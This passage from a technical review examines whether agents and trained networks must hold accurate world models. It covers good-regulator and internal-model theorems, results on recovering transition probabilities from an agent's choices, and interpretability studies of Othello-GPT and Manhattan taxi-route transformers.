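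Berke and colleagues' simulations fit the model as a case with eleven states and two percepts. Full accuracy is impossible with so few percepts, and the theory predicts that evolution will approach the best division of the states into two groups. The agreement between the theory and the simulations is numerical, since Dalla Riva does not prove that the best division must preserve order.

Preserving order is a different requirement from preserving distinctions. Suppose the animal has one sensor that responds to pools that are good for drinking (levels 2 and 3) and another that responds to pools that are good for hiding (levels 3 and 4). Neither sensor resembles a depth gauge, but together they identify every level: neither responds at level 1, only the first at level 2, both at level 3 and only the second at level 4. The pair is perfectly accurate by Dalla Riva's standard, which ignores how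 percepts relate to one another. That would not be enough for a theory that requires percepts to mirror the structure of the world.

The argument depends on the shared encoding. Dalla Riva accepts that if an animal could change its encoding for each task instantly and without penalty, each encoding could be a separate interface, as Hoffman's theory allows. Partial changes, such as those attention produces, would reduce the number of tasks each encoding has to serve and so weaken the pressure to keep distinctions.

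### From natural selection to gradient descent

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors. The results about which encodings have the lowest risk also apply to networks, because they don't depend on how the risk is minimised. If a network must use one encoding for many tasks, any encoding that merges separated states has a higher error than the best possible one.

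The evolutionary results describe populations of agents that reproduce and mutate, so they do not carry over to networks trained by gradient descent. Dalla Riva points out that proving gradient descent reaches the same encodings would need different mathematics. The simulations still give a reason for caution about networks with low error. If two situations differ in a way that rarely affects a network's score during training, the network has little pressure to learn to tell them apart, and confusing them may do more harm when the network is used for something else.

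Whether a network has a shared encoding depends on its design and on how people use it. Many language models process text from left to right, so the internal states they compute for a document can't depend on a question that comes after it. Those states have to be useful for whatever question might follow, which is close to the condition in the theorem. If the question comes first, the states can depend on it, and there is less pressure to preserve information that the question doesn't require.

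Large networks can also make many more distinctions than the simulated animals could. "Good" and "bad" were better than "low" and "high" because the animals had so few distinctions available, and a network with thousands of units per layer has less need to choose. It can keep distinctions that no task requires, since the theorem includes no penalty for them, but it gains nothing by keeping them. Berke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a system able to perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks could devote a separate dimension to each task and remain an interface. The two sensors at the pools are a small example, and they show that such a system might still hold accurate information in an unfamiliar form. A network would also have to learn to read that information out, whereas Dalla Riva assumes that the agent always makes the best possible use of its percepts.

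The number of training tasks is another limit. Dalla Riva proves that a finite sample of tasks is enough to expose every encoding that merges separated states, and that the sufficient number grows only polynomially with the number of states. But if the $N$ states are equally likely, this number grows roughly as $N^5 \log N$ and exceeds $10^{29}$ for a world of a million states. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer tasks may be enough in practice because real-world tasks and states share a great deal of structure, but the theorem does not quantify that effect.

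It also covers only the present state of the environment, not a world model. Some goals require predicting how deep a pool will be after a night of rain, or what will happen if the animal digs a channel. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and co-authors concerns what an agent must know about the effects of its actions to reach such goals.

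## Must an agent that can reach many goals contain an accurate model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved something much weaker than the title, which implies that nothing can control its surroundings well while being badly wrong about them. Other researchers have since tried to prove stronger results. These theorems start from what an agent achieves, so they bear on general problem-solving ability, not on universality or processing capacity.

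### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose the weather outside the warehouse is cold, mild or hot, and a climate controller can heat, cool or do nothing. If it heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather and does nothing in mild weather, the temperature indoors is always 20 degrees, and no controller could make it more predictable. Conant and Ashby showed that a good regulator without unnecessary complexity has one fixed response to each state. They called this assignment of responses to states a model of the system.

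Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem leaves out good regulators that are unnecessarily complex. If opening a vent in mild weather also keeps the warehouse at 20 degrees, a controller that tosses a coin between opening the vent and doing nothing is just as good, but its response to that weather isn't fixed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the response could be the same for every state. If a warehouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in any weather, the best controller never does anything, yet it is a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition.

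### A copy of the disturbance

Control theorists have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which dates to work by Francis and Wonham in the 1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that, under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a working copy of whatever generates them.

Suppose the robot has to hold a steady speed on a sloping floor, which takes an extra push of $d$ from its motor. If the motor supplies only $u$, the robot is too slow by an amount proportional to $d - u$. A simple controller might set $u$ to nine times the shortfall. It then settles at $u = 0.9d$ and stays a tenth short, because without a shortfall it would stop pushing. A better controller keeps adding to its push for as long as there is a shortfall:

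$$u_{t+1} = u_t + c\,(d - u_t), \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

The shortfall now shrinks to zero. After that, $u_{t+1} = u_t$, and the constant slope follows the same rule, $d_{t+1} = d_t$. On a ship that rolled once every ten seconds, the robot's controller would need an internal oscillator with a ten-second period.

The controller does contain a world model, but a narrow one, because it copies the source of the disturbance and may represent nothing else in the building. The classical proof also assumes a linear system whose rules don't change over time, and Ruffini notes that no equally general version exists for nonlinear systems.

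Ruffini proposes a version that doesn't depend on linearity. It compares the Kolmogorov complexity of a system's output with the regulator on and off. Suppose regulation lowers the complexity by $\Delta$ bits, and the world and the regulator share $M$ bits of information. Given the regulated output, the probability of that world and regulator pair is then at most a constant times $2^{M-\Delta}$. Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator very probably carries information about its world.

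That conclusion seems too strong. A device that silences a noisy machine by cutting its power makes the machine's output very simple, yet the device needs to share almost nothing with the machine. The formula gives this pair a low probability because complicated machines are improbable in advance, but anyone who has heard the machine running already knows it is complicated.

### A model that an observer attributes

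Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem about every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. Their agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's internal state updates. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if some set $R$ of good combinations is closed, so that the pair never leaves it once inside. The observer can then attribute a belief to each internal state $x$:

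$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

The belief is the list of environment states $y$ that can accompany $x$. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, in that the new belief always includes every state compatible with the old belief, the action and the sensor reading. It may also include other states, because the agent can forget.

A heater warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Once the room is in this range, only four combinations of heater state and temperature occur: on at 19 or 20, and off at 20 or 21. An observer can say that the thermostat, while on, believes the room is at 19 or 20. One more step of heating brings the room to 20 or 21. If the sensor doesn't register 21, the room must be at 20, which fits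 the belief that it is at 19 or 20.

The thermostat's belief is accurate, but only because the observer constructed it from combinations that really occur. An attributed belief can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so one unchanging belief, however complicated the building around it. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They accept that different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same device, including beliefs about an environment it isn't in. Their theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute about Watt's governor, since an observer may attribute a model to it and van Gelder may still decline to.

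### What an agent reveals by its bets

Richens and colleagues set out to prove a more substantial claim, against Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They require a world model to match the environment to within a stated error.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent always sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

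The simplest goal is to be in a certain state, perhaps while taking a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of $n$ of these sub-goals, where $n$ is its depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh how hard the repair is against how likely it is to find an engineer.

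The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent must do at least 90% as well as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

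$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot gets up a steep ramp with probability 0.7 and otherwise slides back. Its goal is either to sound its horn and then get up the ramp at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or to flash its lights and then get up more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence the number of successes, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose.

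For $k = 6$, the chance of more than six successes is about 65%, so the best robot flashes its lights. For $k = 7$, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it sounds its horn. The switch comes at the median number of successes, 7, and dividing this by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. An observer who has never seen the ramp can get this estimate just by asking the robot for its first move.

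A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place. If $\delta$ is 0.1, it can choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. None of these bets is that close. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts narrow the range. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, reaching the ramp and getting the required result, so ten attempts and the opening signal make a goal of depth 21.

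### How large the errors can be

| Probability of the transition | Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.0015 |

The first two rows show that depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent does only a tenth as well as the best possible one on a plain sequence of 1,001 sub-goals, and loses the same proportion at each, it must do about 99.8% as well as the best agent on each sub-goal.

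The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose the ramp gives way once in a thousand attempts. At depth 101, the permitted error is nearly five times that probability, and at depth 1,001 it is still larger than the probability. The chance that the ramp holds for 50 attempts in a row is 95%, so a robot that believed a collapse to be impossible would choose the right bet for every $k$. To guarantee an error of less than a tenth of the true probability, the robot would have to manage goals with a depth of about 222,000. Some other goal could expose the mistake sooner, but only if success at it depended on a collapse. An agent may therefore be competent over a wide range of goals and have no model of a rare accident.

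### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The recovery algorithm had access only to the agents' policies.

It used a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success is 0.7, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than a single failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. A robot that bets on three successes but switches to the single failure when the run is four reveals that the probability of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

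For agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were wrong by 0.171 on average. For agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more, the average error was 0.031. For comparison, each action had at most five possible outcomes, so their average probability was at least 0.2. Deeper goals helped much less when the agent had little experience. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 reduced the error of the least experienced agents only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because their bets reflected a poor model, which deeper goals only made it possible to recover more exactly.

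All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The average error still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth they could manage at a low average failure rate. This is encouraging for using the method on real systems, which also tend to fail completely at isolated goals.

However, the agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model from an agent's behaviour. It provides no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one. Richens and colleagues rely on the theorem for that claim.

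### Immediate goals and single goals

The second theorem concerns agents that care only about what happens right after their next action. Such an agent can be perfect even if its policy puts no limits on what a transition probability could be. Suppose the robot has two ways of driving at the ramp that work equally often. Either choice is best, whether both work 1% of the time or 99%. The robot's choices fit every probability from 0 to 1, so no one can recover the true value from them.

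The choices may still contain comparative information, since a perfect agent never picks an action that is less likely to achieve its goal than another. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such information a policy contains when it is optimal for a single reward function over time.

They consider an environment with $N$ states and $m$ actions and an observer who starts out treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. A policy that picks one action for each state can take $m^N$ forms. If someone swaps the effects of two actions in a state, the best policy changes accordingly. By this symmetry, each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, and Harwood and colleagues show that ties are negligibly rare. Learning which policy is best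 therefore shrinks the range of possible environments by a factor of $m^N$, which amounts to

$$\log_2 m^N = N \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

In an environment the size of the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment, an optimal policy would give about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full description takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. It shows which action is best in every state but not how well that action works. The 46-bit total is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent maximises its discounted, average or finite total reward.

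The figure depends on how little the observer knows at the start. In a real building, the observer would learn less from the policy in the many situations where the choice of action makes no difference or a stranger could guess the best one. The observer also has to know that the policy is optimal. Still, an agent needs only a little information about the environment to perform one task perfectly, while good performance at a family of deep either-or goals can determine each probability to any desired precision.

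### Which assumptions can go?

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two bets does at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing about any world model it has, so Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. The guarantee is also looser. For a probability of 0.5, 50 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

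Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Some of the original bets cover an enormous number of possible sequences of success and failure. If the agent doesn't act at random and the failure rate is below one half, the bets can be between just two sequences, like the runs of successes and failures in the experiment.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which can then reach a goal without knowing that it has. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the ramp as often as it needs to, so the only decision that matters is the bet at the start. To bet well, the agent must know the probability of success, which requires an accurate world model but not knowledge of its current state.

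Cifuentes acknowledges that the result may fail if delay carries a penalty. It also fails for some environments if the goals concern what the agent observes. The robot described earlier could weigh crates but never see the colour of the paint inside. If its goals are about weights, it can perform perfectly on all of them without knowing anything about the colours. If its goals are about the colours, the theorem implies that a competent robot would have to know how common red paint is. The robot could not have learned this from its own observations, so its designers would have had to build the knowledge in. The theorem describes what a competent agent must contain, but does not establish whether an agent could become competent in a given environment.

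A single failure rate for all goals is another strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose action depends only on the goal and the present state. They prove that if such an agent is suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will do worse than that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. So no suboptimal agent of this type can satisfy the condition set by Richens and colleagues at every depth. This doesn't contradict their result, because they fix the depth in advance.

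Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is $\delta < 0.5$, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For a probability of 0.5, a depth of about 100 and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives about 0.04, roughly half of what the original theorem allows. But the second term doesn't shrink with depth, so the original bound is tighter for very deep goals unless $\delta$ is tiny. Lu and colleagues' algorithm also needs the true probability as an input to issue a certificate, so it checks an agent against a world that the tester already understands.

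The local approach seems closer to how real agents succeed. Lu and colleagues mention tasks on websites, which often depend on a single step such as logging in or submitting an order. An agent that models those steps well can be completely wrong about parts of the site its tasks never involve. This is again task-relative accuracy, but about the effects of actions instead of the present state.

All of these theorems assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. If a contractor coats the ramp with something slippery, the robot's choices no longer suit the ramp, and it fails more often. The theorems then no longer apply to the robot and can't be used to predict how fast it will recover. In 2024, Richens and Everitt published a related theorem showing that agents that adapt to a sufficiently large range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model, which includes which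 variables influence which others.

Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in an old one. Suppose a warning light and a gate in the warehouse always change together. The robot needs only the probability of each combination of light and gate states to plan a route. If a technician disconnects the light, the robot also needs to know whether the light controls the gate or the gate controls the light.

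The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other rules out the inescapable "hell" that kept the dogmatic AIXI in aisle 3. The competence requirement also excludes that agent, because one of the goals would be to go down aisle 4. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence scores an agent on one kind of success, reward, across many environments, whereas Richens and colleagues require success at many goals in one environment.

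The theorem also does not constrain powerful but narrow systems. Deep Blue's speed did not make it competent at any goal in the tournament hall, so we cannot infer from the theorem whether it had a model of the hall. On its assumptions, the theorem rules out an agent that reaches deep goals of the right kind in an environment but is wrong by more than the bound about the effects of its actions there.

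### A model one can recover and a model the agent consults

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They mean that an agent that becomes general enough will have a model in its policy, even if its developers avoided building one in. They add that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Two robots that behave identically can illustrate the difference. One stores the number 0.7 for the ramp and calculates the odds of each bet. The other has a table that lists "lights" for every $k$ up to 6 and "horn" from 7 onwards. An observer can infer 0.7 from either robot if they know what the goals are and that the robot is good at them, but nothing in the second robot's workings uses that number.

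If the ramp gets slippery, the first robot can correct all its bets by changing one number. The second has to correct its table entry by entry, and fixing the bets for ten attempts doesn't fix those for twenty. So two agents with equally accurate recoverable models can differ greatly in how well they would adapt to a change.

The sheer number of possible goals is a good reason to expect general agents to consult a model rather than a table, but this argument isn't part of the proof. Cifuentes estimates that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows as an exponential of an exponential. An agent that handled them all would have to compress its knowledge, and storing the transition probabilities once is an efficient way to do that. The proof, however, needs only a small family of bets for each transition, and a table for those would be quite short.

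Richens and colleagues note that recovery can also underestimate what an agent knows, because the agent may plan badly with an accurate model. If an agent plans well with a false model, the same algorithm returns the false model. A robot that still believed the ramp was dry would keep switching its bets at 7, and an observer who assumed that it was competent would conclude that the ramp still works 70% of the time. To find out whether an agent consults a model at all, researchers have to examine its internal states as well as its choices.

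## Do networks that predict well represent the process behind their data?

Researchers have looked inside many networks trained only to continue sequences, such as the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi, without being given the board or a street map. If such a network predicts well, it may have learned the process that produced the sequences, or it may have learned patterns that predict well enough without it. The ability here is prediction in a single domain, which is much narrower than general problem-solving ability. The accuracy is sometimes that of the network's representation of the present state (where the taxi is) and sometimes that of its world model (where a turn would take it).

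### Why prediction might call for a map

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words, moves or other units) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \ln P(u_{t+1} \mid u_1, \dots, u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the token at step $t$. The loss is small when the network gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

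Suppose the tokens are the turns of a taxi that drives at random, and the taxi has reached a corner where it can go only north or east. A network that has learned only that all four directions are equally common gives each a probability of 1/4, for an average loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A network that tracks the taxi's position gives north and east 1/2 each, which cuts the loss to $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A table of past routes could do this too, but it would take far more memory, because with two choices at every corner there are over a billion routes of 30 turns, whereas Manhattan has fewer than 5,000 intersections. Tracking the position also works for routes that never came up in training. Zhu similarly argues that because people write about events, actions and their consequences, predicting the next word of a text can amount to predicting what an action will lead to.

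Training encourages a network to form a map less strongly than this example suggests. If two corners allow the same turns, a network can confuse them and still predict the next step correctly, so the mistake affects only later predictions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, analyse a simplified version of training and find that next-token prediction makes two internal states more alike mainly when the same token comes next. They also trained small transformers on street-like networks of 100 nodes and compared histories with different next tokens but the same token after that. Under ordinary training, the internal states for such histories were no more alike than those for random pairs. When the transformers were trained to predict two tokens ahead, the similarity was 0.21 higher than for random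 pairs, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Training a network to predict further ahead can also strengthen links that never appear in the data. In a toy model with only two paths, from A through C to E and from B through D to E, two-step training strengthened a link from A to D. Zhong and colleagues reduced such links by also training the network's predicted internal states to match the states it later reached.

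### A board recovered from lists of moves

The best-known evidence that a predictor can represent the process behind its data comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on game records that listed only the square of each move, such as A4. The network received no information about colours, rules or the layout of the board.

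One version of the Othello network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another was trained on roughly 110,000 championship games and had an error rate of 5.17%, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low rates, because when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02%.

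They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact about the world from a network's internal activity. The best probe of the random-game network got only 1.7% of squares wrong when classifying them as black, white or empty, while the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network. This control matters because a flexible probe might compute some of the board from traces of the moves.

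A probe can show that information is present even if the network doesn't use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on that board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors (illegal moves included and legal ones left out) from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for positions that no legal game can reach. The network's predictions therefore depend on the encoded board, which is close to what Shea requires of a structural representation.

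Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's encoding of the board was simpler than it had looked. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, had classified squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy. When the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The network has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each once discs are labelled as the mover's or the opponent's. Such a simple probe has little capacity to work out the board on its own. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found similar board features in all of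 them.

### One model or many local rules?

A 2024 forum post, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", argued instead that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it, and has no general procedure for tracing lines and flipping discs. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4 and certain squares beside it are occupied, B4 now belongs to that player. Nikankin and co-authors described the arithmetic of language models in similar terms the same year.

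Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that Othello-GPT uses more than one method. A network computes in layers, so if it always derived legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut such as checking whether a square is empty and surrounded may be enough. Yet changing the encoded board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network still used the board.

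The two readings are more compatible than they sound. A collection of local rules can compute an accurate board state that the rest of the network can use. But the rules may not work in positions unlike those in the training games, because training shaped each rule to the situations in which it helped. Researchers have to test the network on such positions to find out how much this matters.

### A taxi network with an impossible map

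Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it represents the game. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random has no representation of the grid, but its move is valid in over 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

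The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, and another from random walks through the streets. Both chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

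Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated two routes alike when both had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, since such routes allow exactly the same continuations. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The team also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network did not simply have the right map and make occasional mistakes.

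Detours hurt the shortest-path network much more than the random-walk network. The shortest-path network completed 99% of its routes legally without detours, 69% when the experimenters replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network did no worse when they replaced 10% of its turns, and it still completed 74% of its routes when they replaced three quarters. It completed 51% when they used the legal turns it ranked lowest instead of random ones.

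### The map was there, but the network got lost

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activity at each intersection, then used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. For 89% of the street connections, probes could also predict which intersection a given turn would lead to.

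To test whether the network used these patterns, Beckmann and colleagues waited until a ride was one turn from the destination, then replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. Removing this information left its turns legal but made it bad at reaching distant places.

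The impossible streets came from errors in tracking the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, with most of the variation in 244 of them, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens and the noise grows. Eventually the pattern for another intersection is stronger, and the network takes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map started 32 moves away. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

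The network's world model was accurate, but its representation of the present state was unreliable, as if the warehouse robot had a good floor plan but was sometimes wrong about where it was. The earlier test of routes that meet was also sensitive to this problem. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network had correctly encoded the shared intersection, but it failed the test on 94 of them.

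The explanation is incomplete, however. Artificially strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout each ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, and the score for treating meeting routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A crude correction in one layer may not undo all the damage, or the network may have other faults.

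Their rescue also doesn't extend to the network trained on shortest paths, as this comparison shows.

| Measure | Study | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats routes that meet alike (true map = 1) | Vafa and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds the continuations that separate two intersections (true map = 1) | Vafa and colleagues | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Intersections identifiable at least 90% of the time | Beckmann and colleagues | 12.7% | 99.6% |
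| Street connections recoverable | Beckmann and colleagues | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steered by the internal compass | Beckmann and colleagues | 25.8° | 18.1° |

The shortest-path network represents direction well enough to be useful, but it represents the street layout poorly. We would expect this if training preserves the distinctions that its tasks require. A driver who always takes the best route needs to know little about the streets on either side, while a random walk eventually covers them all. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests and coped with forced moves, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

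Size mattered much less. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers but negligible gains from widening them. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk networks of the same depth. Both had good maps, but a larger share of the narrower network's rides were legal (96.7% against 91.5%). In this case, the extra capacity did not improve the network's knowledge of the streets.

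### Testing a network by what it learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test a network without looking inside it. Scientists use a theory to draw conclusions from a small amount of new data, so how a network extrapolates from a few examples should reveal what it has learned. They call the test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data fit more than one.

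The tester starts with a postulated world model, which consists of a set of states $\Phi$ and a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, an input $x$ is a list of moves and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board. A new task is consistent with the world model if the right answer depends on the state alone,

$$y = g(\phi(x)),$$

for some function $g$. "Does black have more discs?" is such a task, since two lists of moves that produce the same board must have the same answer. The tester creates many small data sets of this kind, trains a fresh copy of the network on each, and looks at its answers to new inputs. When the answers are 0 or 1, there are two scores:

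$$R = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$D = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\hat m$ is the retrained network, and the probabilities are taken over many data sets and pairs of inputs. $R$ is high if the network gives the same answer for inputs with the same state, and $D$ is high if it often gives different answers for inputs with different states. A network that always answered 1 would have a perfect $R$ but a very low $D$. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For continuous answers, they compare the network's extrapolations with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

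### Planets without gravity

Their main example is the solar system. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of planet and sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, as lists of positions. On new systems its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

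They then retrained it on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with similar states. They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

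A larger experiment used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predicted forces. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three did not include distance at all. These formulas probably indicate that the predictions followed no simple law, since such a search has to return something. But the same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions, so it could have found the law if the network had been using it.

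One objection is that the positions may not have contained all the information the test required. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, because the sun pulls a heavier planet more strongly but that planet is also harder to move. The network therefore couldn't infer the planet's mass from its orbit. This can't explain all of the failure, though. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses and leaves only distance and direction. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and got nearly identical results.

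The network may still represent orbits accurately, in a form closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. Ellipses are enough to predict positions, so such a network would meet the standard of task-relative accuracy. A low score shows only that the network does not extrapolate as if it had the particular world model the tester specified, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify one is a limitation.

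### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on Othello, and between 99.2% and 99.9% of their top predictions were legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $D$. An untrained transformer that learned the same small tasks from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had not made the trained transformer extrapolate by board position. In a simpler world, a line of five positions on which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although it never predicted an illegal step.

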